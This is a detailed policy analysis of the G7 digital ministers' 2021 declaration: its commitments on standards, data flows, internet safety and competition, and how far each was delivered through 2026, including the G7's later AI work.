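# The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Declaration of 28 April 2021

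## What the declaration is and how to judge whether it was carried out

The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Declaration is a legally non-binding political agreement on technology policy. Ministers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted it online on 28 April 2021. It has four annexes and covers six areas of work, from the supply of telecoms equipment to electronic shipping documents. Some of its undertakings have a deadline and a responsible body, while others are only shared opinions, so whether the ministers carried them out has to be judged separately for each one.

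### The G7 and its ministers

The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal club of wealthy democracies. Six of them first met at Rambouillet in France in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The EU attends the summits but does not count as one of the seven and never takes the chair (Malay Mail, 2026). According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence or permanent secretariat.

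Each calendar year, one of the seven countries holds the presidency. It hosts the leaders' summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings and pays for the work. It also sets the agenda, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and that gives it a good deal of influence over what the others sign. The UK held the presidency in 2021, followed by Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and, in 2026, France.

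Below leader level, G7 ministers meet in tracks, each covering a policy field, and usually finish by agreeing a joint declaration. The UK Government's *The 2021 UK G7 Presidency Report* records seven tracks in 2021 and more than 80 meetings of ministers, officials and outside groups. *G7 tech leaders agree bold new proposals to boost online safety worldwide* (2021), a press release from the British ministry in charge, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), describes the digital declaration as the first of seven. Digital ministers were still issuing declarations five years later, and the one agreed in Paris on 29 May 2026 covers AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and children's safety online (G7, 2026).

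### Adoption and the guests

Oliver Dowden, the British digital secretary, chaired the two-day 2021 meeting by video. Its theme was "building back better", a slogan at the time for recovery from COVID-19. Four guest countries, Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa, joined only on the second day, 29 April, according to *Results of G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2021) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. So did the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and groups representing business and young people. The Japanese list of members omits Canada, evidently by mistake, since DCMS counted Canada among the signatories.

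So the guests arrived after the G7 had adopted its text. DCMS's *Statement* (2021) on the second day thanked "like-minded partners" for their input and reported that the four countries wished to work with the G7 on the benefits of modern technology. K-ERC's *S. Korea calls for free movement of data at G-7 digital ministers* (2021) reports that South Korea's science minister, Choi Ki-young, used the session to call for the free movement of data and to support electronic trade documents and internet security.

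Some guests also endorsed particular annexes. In the British government's copy of Annex 3, the G7 internet safety principles, each page has a line recording endorsement by South Korea, Australia and South Africa. The British copy of Annex 4, the G7 framework on electronic trade documents, has a similar line listing only South Korea and Australia. Neither annex lists India. It is unclear whether any guests endorsed Annexes 1 and 2. The copy of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2021) on the Japanese ministry's website has no endorsement lines on any annex, including the two that guests did endorse, so the lack of a line on Annexes 1 and 2 there doesn't show that no guests endorsed them.

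### How the text is built

The ministers called their six areas of work "interventions". Each has its own passage in the main text, and four also have an annex with the detail. The annex numbers do not match the order of the interventions, because telecoms comes first and has no annex.

| Intervention, in the order of the text | Where the detail is | Guest endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and other digital supply chains | Main text only | No annex to endorse |
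| Digital technical standards (agreed specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together) | Annex 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Data free flow with trust (letting data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property) | Annex 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Internet safety | Annex 3 | South Korea, Australia, South Africa |
| Digital competition | Main text only | No annex to endorse |
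| Electronic transferable records (digital documents, such as an electronic bill of lading, whose holder can claim the goods or money they stand for) | Annex 4 | South Korea, Australia |

An annex does not make a promise firmer. Competition has no annex, yet the ministers' passage on it includes two meetings planned for 2021, while much of Annex 3 describes what the ministers believe companies should do. The six interventions sit between an introduction and a closing passage. In the introduction, the ministers set out their democratic values and their opposition to internet shutdowns. In the closing passage, they recommended the same topics to the leaders' summit in Cornwall that June and welcomed a British plan for a conference called the Future Tech Forum.

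### Where the agenda came from

Much of the declaration came from the British government. In the notes to its press release, DCMS listed British projects that correspond closely to the G7 items: a planned law on harmful online content, a new Digital Markets Unit to deal with the largest platforms, a £250 million programme to widen the choice of telecoms suppliers, and a Law Commission study of electronic trade documents. The department also traced the internet safety principles to the government's Online Harms White Paper. For other parts, the ministers built on earlier summit work: Italy's 2017 G7 declaration for standards, work under France's 2019 G7 presidency for competition, and the G20 declarations of 2019 and 2020 for data.

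Business groups asked for many of the same things that spring. The British technology trade association techUK published its recommendations for the presidency on 18 March. The Business 7 (B7), a group of the G7 countries' business federations, followed with 24 recommendations to the digital ministers. One member, the CBI (2021), published them on 26 April, two days before the meeting.

The B7 (2021) wanted governments to identify the legal, regulatory and technical obstacles to electronic trade documents, and wanted each country to put a single department in charge. Annex 4 contains close versions of both requests. But the B7 paper came out on 26 April, and ministers adopted the declaration on 28 April after long negotiation, so the paper can hardly have shaped the text unless the B7 had pressed the same points in private beforehand. On other points, business was plainly backing plans it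 knew already existed. The B7 endorsed a "G7 goal" of drawing up roadmaps on data, with a list of subjects that nearly matches the four in Annex 2, and it welcomed the Future Tech Forum as the British government's proposal.

After the ministers adopted the declaration, techUK published an article arguing, intervention by intervention, that it reflected the association's recommendations. The declaration did cover the subjects techUK had raised, but the article overstates how closely it followed the substance of the recommendations. For example, techUK had asked the G7 to align research and standards on Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from different makers' interchangeable parts. The ministers reported only that they had considered how to explore open networks.

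The article also leaves out the many requests that the ministers did not grant. The B7 devoted a chapter to cybersecurity, with six recommendations on matters such as holding states to account for cyberattacks and sharing incident data. None of the six interventions takes these up. The federations also wanted the G7 to hold the Future Tech Forum every year, oppose laws that force companies to hand over source code, and commit to a timetable for bringing national law into line with the United Nations' model law on electronic trade documents. The ministers promised to promote compatible laws but set no timetable for passing them.

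The ministers also gave artificial intelligence no intervention of its own, although both the B7 and techUK asked for cooperation on regulating it. techUK also wanted the leaders to discuss how to build trust in decisions made by algorithms. Its *Tech7 outline key recommendations for the G7* describes a joint appeal by technology associations from the G7 countries and the EU. One of the appeal's four objectives was the ethical and responsible adoption of emerging technologies.

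### What a non-binding declaration can do

The G7 cannot make law. It has no court, no power to impose fines and no staff of its own to follow up on late work. A government that ignored the declaration would not break a treaty, and the declaration did not oblige parliaments to pass bills or companies to change their services. The ministers therefore "urge" online services to base their safety policies on evidence and "invite" the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, to convene a meeting.

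Such a declaration can have modest effects. Ministers can direct their own officials to act on it, and those officials can plan around a date in the agreed text. Later presidencies can start from wording that everyone has already accepted, which saves months of negotiation. Legislators, journalists and lobbyists can quote the text when they press a government to act. The penalty for failure is embarrassment, and only if somebody notices. Failures are harder to notice once the presidency passes to another country with its own agenda, as it did at the end of 2021.

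### Four questions for any promise

A reader can test each undertaking by asking:

1. **What did the ministers promise?** A meeting or a publication is easy to check. "Support", "promote" and "champion" are much harder, because almost any activity will satisfy them.
2. **Who has to do it?** Sometimes there is a named body. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had to lead one event on data. More often the text has only "we" or "our officials".
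3. **By when?** The experts on electronic trade documents had to meet in October 2021. Officials had to resume the telecoms discussion "later in the year". Many promises have no date.
4. **What record would show it?** The best evidence comes from somebody other than the government that made the promise, or is something anyone can inspect, such as a statute.

A genuine record can still prove less than the ministers promised. In Annex 2 they undertook to build an evidence base on data localisation, meaning rules that require companies to keep data inside a country. The UK Government's *G7 Digital & Technology Roundtable* (2021) is an official note of an event on that subject, which techUK ran in Leeds on 22 September 2021. It shows that two panels of experts discussed data localisation, which is at most a start on an evidence base.

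The Future Tech Forum is an easier case because the declaration named a host and a month, and the event is well documented. The ministers welcomed the UK's plan to host it in September 2021, so that democratic governments, industry and academics could discuss technology's role in open societies. The UK held it two months late. According to the chair's statement of 3 December, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), it took place on 29 and 30 November with representatives from more than 20 countries. DCMS's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, published in spring 2022, lists 200 participants, some at London's Science Museum and some online, and describes the Forum as a commitment under the G7 presidency.

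The ministers had promised only a discussion, so whether the Forum achieved much is separate from whether they kept their promise. The B7 wanted the Forum to be held every year, but this did not happen. In December 2021 the UK Government called it "inaugural" and undertook to explore similar meetings in future. By the following spring DCMS was describing it as "designed as a one-off event", with the conversation to continue through the OECD. This was a retreat from the December statement, but it did not break any commitment in the April declaration.

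In the introduction to the G7 text, the ministers affirmed that they opposed measures which may undermine democratic values, such as government-imposed internet shutdowns and network restrictions, but they did not commit to doing anything about them. They gave no body a task and set no date, and it is hard to think of a document that would prove delivery. A G7 government that cut off its own citizens' internet would contradict the stance, but years without such a shutdown would not show that the stance had any effect. The Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a United States initiative, returned to the subject in April 2022. This shows that some governments still held the view, but it cannot count as delivery because the G7 ministers had not promised any action.

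### The UK Presidency Statement

For most of the other undertakings, the main record from 2021 is the UK Presidency Statement, which the UK G7 Presidency (2021) issued on 30 November, near the end of its term. It goes through the six interventions in order and lists meetings, new groups and publications. In its report on the whole year, the UK Government linked to this Statement for the digital track, but to the ministers' communiqués for finance, health and trade.

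The UK government, whose work is being judged, wrote the Statement and issued it in the name of its G7 presidency. *UK signs series of international digital agreements at first Future Tech Forum*, a government press release of the day before, announced it as a statement "celebrating progress". As one would expect, the Statement is favourable to the government. It gives the November dates of the Forum without mentioning that the Forum had been planned for September, and it gives 15 November as the date of the experts' meeting on electronic trade documents without mentioning that the deadline had been October.

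The UK Government's press release is even less reliable. It lists "reforming domestic legislation" for electronic trade documents among the year's progress, but the Statement records only that governments had examined their own legal frameworks between June and October, that the experts had met, and that the UK had proposed working towards a roadmap for reform.

Even so, the Statement is useful, mostly for its specific claims. For example, the UK G7 Presidency reported that national competition authorities had published a compendium of their approaches to digital markets, which anyone can check by looking for the compendium. But "significant progress" and "increased cooperation" are the presidency's assessments of its own work, and they need support from later, more solid evidence, such as a change in the law or a working group that was still meeting years afterwards.

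## What it says about AI and technical standards

The ministers mention artificial intelligence only once in the declaration and its annexes, in the third part of Annex 1, which covers digital technical standards. There they undertook to help ensure that technical standards "consider" recognised international norms, and they gave four examples: the OECD's principles on AI, the OECD's principles for internet policy, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) code of good practice for standards, and a WTO committee decision on how to develop international standards.

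The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as guidance for trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. The G7 ministers added nothing to the principles and did not say which standards should reflect them or who would check that they did. Elsewhere in the declaration, the ministers called for inclusive standard-setting in "emerging digital technologies", a category that presumably includes AI.

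The G7 leaders went slightly further on AI than their digital ministers had. The ministers did not name the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that began work in June 2020 and later merged its activity with the OECD's. The leaders named it in paragraph 33 of their communiqué from the summit at Carbis Bay, Cornwall, dated 13 June 2021. They said they would aim to rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" to AI, looking ahead to a GPAI summit in Paris that November. In the same paragraph they endorsed Annex 1. In paragraph 32 they noted that algorithms had sometimes entrenched or amplified historic biases, and they supported common principles of data collection to help organisations deal with bias in their own systems.

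Annex 1 is the relevant part of the G7 declaration, but it refers to AI only once, and nearly all of it would read the same without that reference. The declaration could seem to be about AI because the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, keeps it in its online library.

### How standards bodies work

Most technical standards are voluntary. Manufacturers follow them because a phone or router that doesn't meet them won't work with other manufacturers' devices. The process for developing a standard depends on the body that writes it.

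The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core protocols. Anyone can join its mailing lists and propose a draft. Engineers, many of them employed by technology companies, argue over the draft until the working group reaches rough consensus, and countries have no vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, one per country, which send experts to committees and vote on the result. ISO and the IEC have a joint committee on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies can join its standards arm, ITU-T, and do much of the drafting there, but member states are in charge.

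Governments care about technical standards because a protocol's design can affect how easily a network operator can identify or block a user. Standards can also acquire legal weight, because WTO rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.

The G7 prefers the term "multi-stakeholder" for the open way of working. Marco Hogewoning of the RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, points out that nobody invented this model. The term describes how internet engineers had already worked for decades and distinguishes their practice from decision-making by states, as at the ITU.

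### What the ministers promised in Annex 1

Annex 1 has three parts. Under "Share and Coordinate", G7 ministers promised to encourage discussion of important standards issues, following a side event held earlier in 2021. They also promised to share good practice and support publicity about the importance of taking part in standard-setting.

"Contribute" covers the governments' own role in standards work. Civil society groups, companies, academics and standards bodies had told the side event that governments could help in specific areas. The ministers agreed for standards with serious consequences for citizens, democratic values or prosperity, and singled out the internet, telecoms and emerging technologies. They said they would work with others to make the development of internet protocols more inclusive, and would track new standards proposals that might have a wider effect on society.

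The "Enable and Empower" part, where the AI Principles appear, is mostly about who takes part in setting standards. Attending standards meetings for years takes a good deal of time and money, which large companies have but charities usually lack. The ministers promised to support training for civil society and other experts and to help under-represented groups overcome barriers to entry, for example by including civil society representatives in national delegations. They also wanted standards bodies to coordinate to avoid duplicating each other's work.

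Nearly all of these commitments begin with "facilitate", "support", "work" or "help", and none has a date. The ministers set no budget and named no standard. The firmest promise, in the annex's introduction, is that each G7 member would designate a point of contact so that officials could share information and coordinate with one another and with outsiders.

### The dispute over state-led standards

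In both the main text and Annex 1, the ministers opposed "government-imposed approaches that fundamentally seek to reshape the digital technical standards ecosystem". They named no government or proposal. Judging by the timing and wording, the most likely target was "New IP", a plan for new internet protocols that the Chinese company Huawei had taken to the ITU.

The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the internet's open development, described a proposal to ITU-T for long-term research towards a "top-down design for the future network". Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020) reported that Huawei presented the proposed technology as vital for self-driving cars and a kind of holographic communication, and said it was open to scientists and engineers everywhere.

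Some of the objections to New IP were technical. The Internet Society warned in a Q&A that New IP's addressing scheme would not work with the existing one, so the internet would probably break up into separate networks running different protocols. TechSpot's *Huawei's proposal to replace TCP/IP is going nowhere fast* reports that the IETF saw no evidence that anyone needed a single new system designed from the top down, and that Huawei had ignored much of the work already done to improve the current protocols.

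Other critics objected that New IP would change who governs the internet. According to Hogewoning, staff at Huawei and its research arm Futurewei had made clear more than once that they saw New IP as a chance to redesign internet governance to be top-down. *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*, from the American telecoms industry association TIA, argues that New IP would give network operators a lot of control over traffic and over which devices could connect, and that a government could then pressure the operators. TIA isn't neutral, since its members benefit from industry-led standards, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

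There is a reasonable case for the G7's position. Moving protocol design to a body of states would give governments that censor the internet more say over how it works, and incompatible protocols would be a loss for everyone.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic specialists, makes the opposing case in *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020). It argues that a country whose economy and technical capacity approach those of the United States will naturally want to influence global standards. It also rejects the claim that selling Chinese telecoms equipment amounts to exporting Communist Party control. Besides, the Chinese government already censors and monitors its citizens very effectively with today's protocols, so defeating New IP would do little to help them.

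The G7 governments were also involved in standards. At Carbis Bay, G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on their engagement with standards organisations and on appointments to them. A Chinese official might fairly ask how that differs from what the G7 was complaining about. The best answer is that the G7 wanted to win arguments inside the existing bodies, while New IP's backers wanted to move the decisions to a different kind of body. That distinction holds up, at least if Hogewoning is right about Huawei's aims. But the ministers offered no test for when government influence becomes government imposition, which makes it easy to apply the principle only to rivals.

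Under the German presidency in May 2022, G7 ministers restated their opposition to government-imposed approaches in almost the same words as the 2021 declaration. In March 2024, under Italy, they reaffirmed their support for standards led by the private sector and expressed concern about any proposals that would undermine the multi-stakeholder governance of the internet. In Paris in May 2026, they did not repeat the objection to government-imposed approaches.

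### What became of the Points of Contact Group

The governments kept their promise to designate contacts. In November 2021 the UK G7 Presidency reported that G7 members and partners had set up a Digital Technical Standards Points of Contact Group, identified "standards of shared interest" and found ways to share information. The presidency did not list the standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned AI.

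After that the group is hard to trace. In the standards section of their 2022 declaration, G7 ministers mentioned an expert workshop that April and a larger event planned for September, but not the group. They did not mention it in 2023, when they made new promises about AI standards, or in the standards paragraph of their March 2024 declaration. They could have disclosed more, as they did in the 2024 declaration when they welcomed a similar contact group on semiconductors and listed its intended subjects, including research priorities, sustainable manufacturing and channels for coordinating in a crisis.

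In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, G7 ministers welcomed the continuation of the standards group's work and that of the semiconductor group. This is good evidence that the standards group outlived the British presidency by more than four years, which is unusual for something set up by a forum with no permanent staff. The declaration does not show what the group achieved, since it describes no meeting, document or agreed position.

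There seems to be no public account of the group working on AI standards. It may have done so privately, since its officials already discuss standards with each other. But in Annex 1 the ministers promised to improve information sharing, and the public record shows only that the people meant to share the information were in contact.

### The open internet pledge and its score

In Annex 1, the ministers also promised to work on the inclusive development of internet protocols that would protect an "open, interoperable, reliable, and secure Internet", one that is unfragmented and supports freedom, innovation and trust. At Carbis Bay, the G7 leaders repeated this wording almost unchanged but made a much broader commitment, to preserve such an internet as a whole.

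The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, whose volunteers track what governments do after each summit, chose the leaders' version of this pledge as one of 22 to assess out of the 429 made in Cornwall. The *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022) gave it a compliance score of +0.75, or 88%, for the period from 14 June 2021 to 11 June 2022.

A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. Canada, Germany, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU each got +1, while France and Italy got 0, for an average of 0.75. The group converts scores to percentages by treating −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%, so 0.75 becomes 87.5%, rounded up to 88%. This does not mean that the G7 did 88% of what it promised, since it would score 50% even if every member had complied only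 partially.

Kieffer and Regimbal's *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2022), which covers the period to 1 February 2022, splits the pledge into six qualities: open, interoperable, reliable, secure, unfragmented, and supportive of freedom, innovation and trust. A government needed strong action on at least five of them for full marks, and action on two to four for partial marks. The report credits France with new mobile frequencies for its overseas territories, stronger powers for its telecoms regulator and a plan for open-source software, but finds too little action on fragmentation, innovation and trust. It counts Italy's new national cybersecurity agency and its paper on international law in cyberspace towards only the open and secure qualities.

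Some of the evidence has little to do with the pledge. Japan's list includes an agreement to supply Vietnam with defence equipment, Canada's includes an open letter urging organisations to guard against ransomware, and the UK's includes a rural broadband programme. Governments would probably have done most of these things without the summit, and the method is not designed to identify which actions the pledge caused.

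The bigger problem with using the 88% as a score for Annex 1 of the April declaration is that the group was scoring the leaders. The ministers made a narrower promise about who takes part in designing internet protocols, and the group's cases for Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan contain nothing on that.

### Was the declaration an early step in the G7's work on AI?

By April 2021 the G7 had been discussing AI for about five years, and the declaration came during a quiet period between two busier ones.

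| Date | G7 text or event | What it did on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Discussions under Japan's presidency | Opened an international discussion of AI principles |
| June 2018 | Leaders, Charlevoix | Agreed a Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence |
| August 2019 | Leaders, Biarritz | Promised to share AI research and bring international initiatives together |
| June 2020 | Launch of GPAI | Created a body for AI cooperation, with G7 support |
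| **28 April 2021** | **Digital ministers, online** | **Cited the OECD AI Principles once, in an annex** |
| June 2021 | Leaders, Carbis Bay | Backed GPAI and noted algorithmic bias |
| May 2022 | Digital ministers, Germany | Mentioned AI only as a plan for Japan's 2023 presidency |
| April 2023 | Digital ministers, Takasaki | Agreed an action plan on trustworthy AI and planned talks on generative AI |
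| May 2023 | Leaders, Hiroshima | Asked ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process |
| March 2024 | Industry and digital ministers, Italy | Undertook to carry forward the Process's principles and code of conduct |
| December 2025 | Industry and digital ministers, Montréal | Promoted AI in government and small firms |
| May 2026 | Digital ministers, Paris | Made secure AI and AI adoption two of four priorities |

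The leaders' commitments follow the same pattern. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 summit, one in 2019, none in 2020, one in 2021, none in 2022, six in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 47 in a single statement on AI in 2025. The 2021 commitment is the sentence on GPAI. The counts are rough, because a vague aim counts as much as a specific task, and they leave out what ministers agreed. Still, 2021 would not be a big year for AI under any plausible way of counting.

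When G7 ministers summarised their work on AI at Takasaki in April 2023, they listed the 2016 discussion, the OECD Principles of 2019 and the launch of GPAI in 2020, but nothing from 2021. They cited the British presidency's work on data and digital infrastructure elsewhere in the same declaration, so they had not forgotten that presidency.

The best argument on the other side is that Annex 1 may have supplied a template for the Takasaki declaration two years later. In an annex to that declaration, G7 ministers resolved to raise awareness of work on international AI standards, build people's ability to take part in it, and encourage adoption of the results. The first two commitments closely resemble promises in Annex 1, with "AI" added. In the main text, the ministers also backed AI standards developed through private sector-led processes, much as they had for digital standards in general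 in 2021. But they did not cite Annex 1 in the Takasaki annex, and Annex 1 itself built on an Italian G7 declaration of 2017. G7 leaders had also linked AI with standards before 2021, at Charlevoix, where they encouraged voluntary codes, standards or guidelines to improve the digital security of AI.

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, started the busier period. Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) reports that the leaders in Hiroshima wanted international technical standards for trustworthy AI but accepted that members might take different routes to it. The communiqué text in CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* shows that the leaders also told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI.

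The Process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. An OECD-supported reporting framework followed, in which participating organisations describe how they apply the code. In Paris in 2026, G7 ministers commended a revised version and noted that many more companies were taking part. None of this is binding, but it gives outsiders something to inspect, unlike a reference to the OECD Principles in a list of examples.

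By the Montréal meeting, the emphasis had moved towards getting people to use AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) records the launch of a G7 AI Network to promote its use in the public sector, and a blueprint for adoption by small and medium-sized companies. The G7 (2025) also planned a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share to avoid duplicating work.

In Paris the ministers continued their work on AI adoption and returned to the subject of risk. They recognised that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and France undertook to start discussions on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. The ministers also agreed on shared language for describing how open AI models are. By then the G7's work on competition and children's online safety also covered AI, which the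 ministers had not mentioned when they addressed those two subjects in 2021.

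## The promises on data flows and internet safety

The ministers made some of their most checkable promises in Annex 2, on data. Those in Annex 3, on internet safety, are looser.

### Data free flow with trust and its obstacles

The G20, a larger group of economies that includes China and India, first raised data free flow with trust (DFFT) during Japan's presidency in 2019, according to Chatham House. Data localisation rules restrict that flow. Suppose a ten-person firm in Leeds sells payroll software and keeps all its customers' records on servers in Britain. A country where it has 20 customers then passes a law that payroll records must stay on its own territory. To keep those customers, the firm has to rent servers there, maintain a second copy of its system and pay a local lawyer. A multinational could absorb the cost, but the small firm may well pull out. The country might still have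 a decent reason for its law, since payroll records include bank details and its courts cannot easily enforce orders over data held in Britain.

Restrictions on data flows were multiplying when the ministers met. *Actions to Make “Data Free Flow with Trust” Operational in Practice* (Aaronson, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that governments introduced 287 measures on the use, transfer and storage of data between 2010 and 2020. Many of them restricted data flows.

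### Evidence on data localisation

In the first part of Annex 2, G7 ministers said they needed more evidence on the economic and social effects of data localisation. They promised to collect it from national authorities, academics and business groups, and to use it in discussions at the G20, the OECD and elsewhere. They set no deadline for this work and named nobody to lead it.

The main event on data localisation was the roundtable in Leeds on 22 September 2021. According to the UK Government's note, panellists thought localisation was less of a barrier for large companies but could drive small ones out of a market. One pointed out that women own and lead many small firms, and wanted a better understanding of how localisation affects them. These observations are sensible, but the note doesn't give costs, the number of firms affected or a comparison between countries.

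The G7 governments took a position without waiting for the evidence. On 22 October, a month after the roundtable, their trade ministers agreed Digital Trade Principles, in which they expressed concern that localisation rules were serving protectionist ends and undermining open societies. In May 2022 the digital ministers adopted a new action plan, in which they again promised work on "better understanding data localisation measures", including their effect on small firms. The repeated promise suggests that the G7 had not yet built the evidence base.

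### The two events for regulators

The second part of Annex 2 covers regulatory cooperation. The ministers wanted officials to build on the OECD's study of what countries' rules on data transfers have in common, and they asked for two events in 2021.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) led an online data protection meeting of regulators from all seven G7 countries on 7 and 8 September 2021 (ICO, *G7 data protection and privacy authorities' meeting*, 2021). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attended for the United States, which has no separate data protection authority like those in Europe.

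The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Communique* (2021) lists seven topics, including online tracking, government access to data, cross-border transfers and artificial intelligence. On AI, the regulators agreed to argue that they should have a central role in governing it, to discuss principles for its responsible development, and to share information about new uses. They also called for "red lines" for AI systems that are incompatible with fundamental rights, and said that data minimisation, the rule against collecting more personal data than a purpose requires, must apply to AI. The digital ministers' April declaration contained nothing comparable.

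The ICO did what the ministers had asked, on time. The regulators also agreed to meet again in 2022 under Germany's presidency, although the ministers had not asked them to.

The other event was supposed to bring data protection authorities together with other digital regulators. There seems to be no public record that it happened. The UK G7 Presidency did not mention it in its Statement that November, but the data events listed there were only examples, so the omission isn't conclusive. The September meeting is a poor substitute because, although the data protection authorities discussed working with competition regulators, the only outside speakers in their communiqué came from the OECD and the World Economic Forum. The event probably never took place, since the presidency had good reason to publicise something its own ministers had promised.

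### Government access to private data

Police and intelligence agencies often obtain personal data from companies. This makes other countries wary of sending data to places where the agencies have wide powers, and it has caused years of legal trouble between the EU and the United States. In Annex 2 the ministers promised to support the aims of an OECD group that was drafting common principles for this kind of access.

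The OECD's members and the EU adopted the resulting declaration on government access to personal data on 14 December 2022. Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023) describes it as a clear but not legally binding statement of the values that governments share. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data*, its principles require a legal basis and a legitimate aim for any demand, prior approval, careful handling of the data, transparency, oversight, and a way for people to seek redress.

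Awkward questions remain open about data that agencies buy from brokers, collect from publicly available sources, or accept from companies that volunteer it. *OECD Countries Adopt Agreement on Government Access to Personal Data* (2022), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that the governments only noted calls to identify the safeguards that countries already share in these areas.

The G7 ministers kept this promise, but "support" was easy to promise, and they can't take much credit for the OECD declaration. According to ICC's *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022), the declaration followed two years of discussions, so these would have begun around the end of 2020, several months before the G7 meeting.

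### Data sharing in priority sectors

The last part of Annex 2 is about getting organisations to share more data where it would help the public. The ministers promised workshops to choose priority areas, and suggested transport, net zero emissions, research, education and natural disasters. They also promised an expert-led forum on what helps or hinders sharing. It could cover privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it.

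The UK presidency reported a series of workshops on sectors where data sharing could help consumers, competition, climate targets and responses to emergencies. It did not publish a list of chosen sectors or mention the forum separately. The ministers had also said they would "meaningfully accelerate" the development of data sharing practices that all members could accept, but there is no sign of any such practice from 2021.

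In the 2022 action plan, the ministers kept the heading about priority sectors but didn't name any. They focused instead on exchanging knowledge about "international data spaces", which are arrangements for organisations to share data voluntarily under agreed conditions.

### From the 2021 roadmap to 2026

Later presidencies built on the 2021 roadmap. The German action plan of 2022 kept all four of its subjects and added digital trade. Japan then pushed for a more permanent arrangement. In the 2023 declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers acknowledged that there might be gaps in international governance and committed to a new "institutional arrangement for partnership" to bring together governments and others on data flows. G7 leaders endorsed it at Hiroshima that May (G7, 2023). In a Japan Times article, Taro Kono, then Japan's digital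 minister, described it as being under the OECD (Kono, 2024). The OECD now has a community of DFFT experts, according to its *Data free flow with trust*.

This was an improvement on 2021 because the OECD, unlike the G7, has permanent staff. It is unclear whether it has made data transfers easier. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) noted the new arrangement but found that putting the "trust" part of DFFT into practice remained difficult.

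By then ministers were giving DFFT less space. TECH7 (2026), a coalition of technology associations, credits Canada's 2025 presidency with reaffirming it. In Paris in May 2026, the ministers gave it one sentence, which set no new task. Japan still argued for it there. Its Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* records the agency's vice-minister calling DFFT a key concept behind all four of the meeting's priorities.

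The data protection authorities' meetings have lasted better. Canada's regulator hosted them in June 2025 (G7 data protection and privacy authorities, 2025), and they met again online that December. *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities’ 2026 projects* (MLex, 2025) reports that they planned joint work on AI agents, cybersecurity, smart glasses and the conditions for international data transfers. They held their sixth annual meeting in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to *G7 privacy chiefs push safer digital spaces for children* (Khan, 2026).

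In Paris, the G7 data protection and privacy authorities (2026) discussed how AI agents can make personal data harder to protect because they act with little human intervention and rely on complicated supply chains. The authorities welcomed a Japanese repository of their public enforcement cases and a British paper on children's privacy and connected home devices. They expect to meet next in 2027, under United States leadership. The ministers had asked for one event in 2021, so an annual forum is much more than they promised.

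### Does looking for "commonalities" avoid the real differences?

Much of this work relies on finding "commonalities", features that the members' data rules already share. Governments risk listing what they agree on without addressing the differences that block data flows.

*Data transfer and digital trade destined to stay perplexing*, Karlin Lillington's column in the Irish Times, criticises the G7 trade ministers' principles of October 2021, which use the same language as the declaration. Lillington argues that commonalities won't address the deep problem, which is that G7 members think about privacy in fundamentally different ways. The column also quotes Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a privacy specialist at a Washington think tank, who thought the principles mostly reinforced the current state of affairs.

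A list of shared features would not have resolved the dispute between the EU and the United States over data transfers, for example. The EU's highest court struck down their first transfer agreement, Safe Harbour, and in 2020 its replacement, Privacy Shield, because of what American law let intelligence agencies do.

The regulators were divided too. In September 2021 the FTC and its G7 counterparts agreed to support progress on government access, including at the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of privacy regulators. In October the FTC abstained when the Assembly adopted a resolution on that subject calling for independent oversight and redress.

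Defenders of the approach can point to the principles, including oversight and redress, that the United States adopted as an OECD member in December 2022. National security and law enforcement officials took part in the talks on these principles alongside privacy officials, for the first time according to the ICC. Allen & Overy's *Global policy makers take further steps* counts the declaration among several developments that could bring privacy regimes closer together. Another reason for optimism, from Aaronson and colleagues, is that Japan and South Korea have met the requirements of both the EU and the Asia-Pacific group APEC, even though the EU judges whether a destination country protects data adequately and APEC certifies individual companies.

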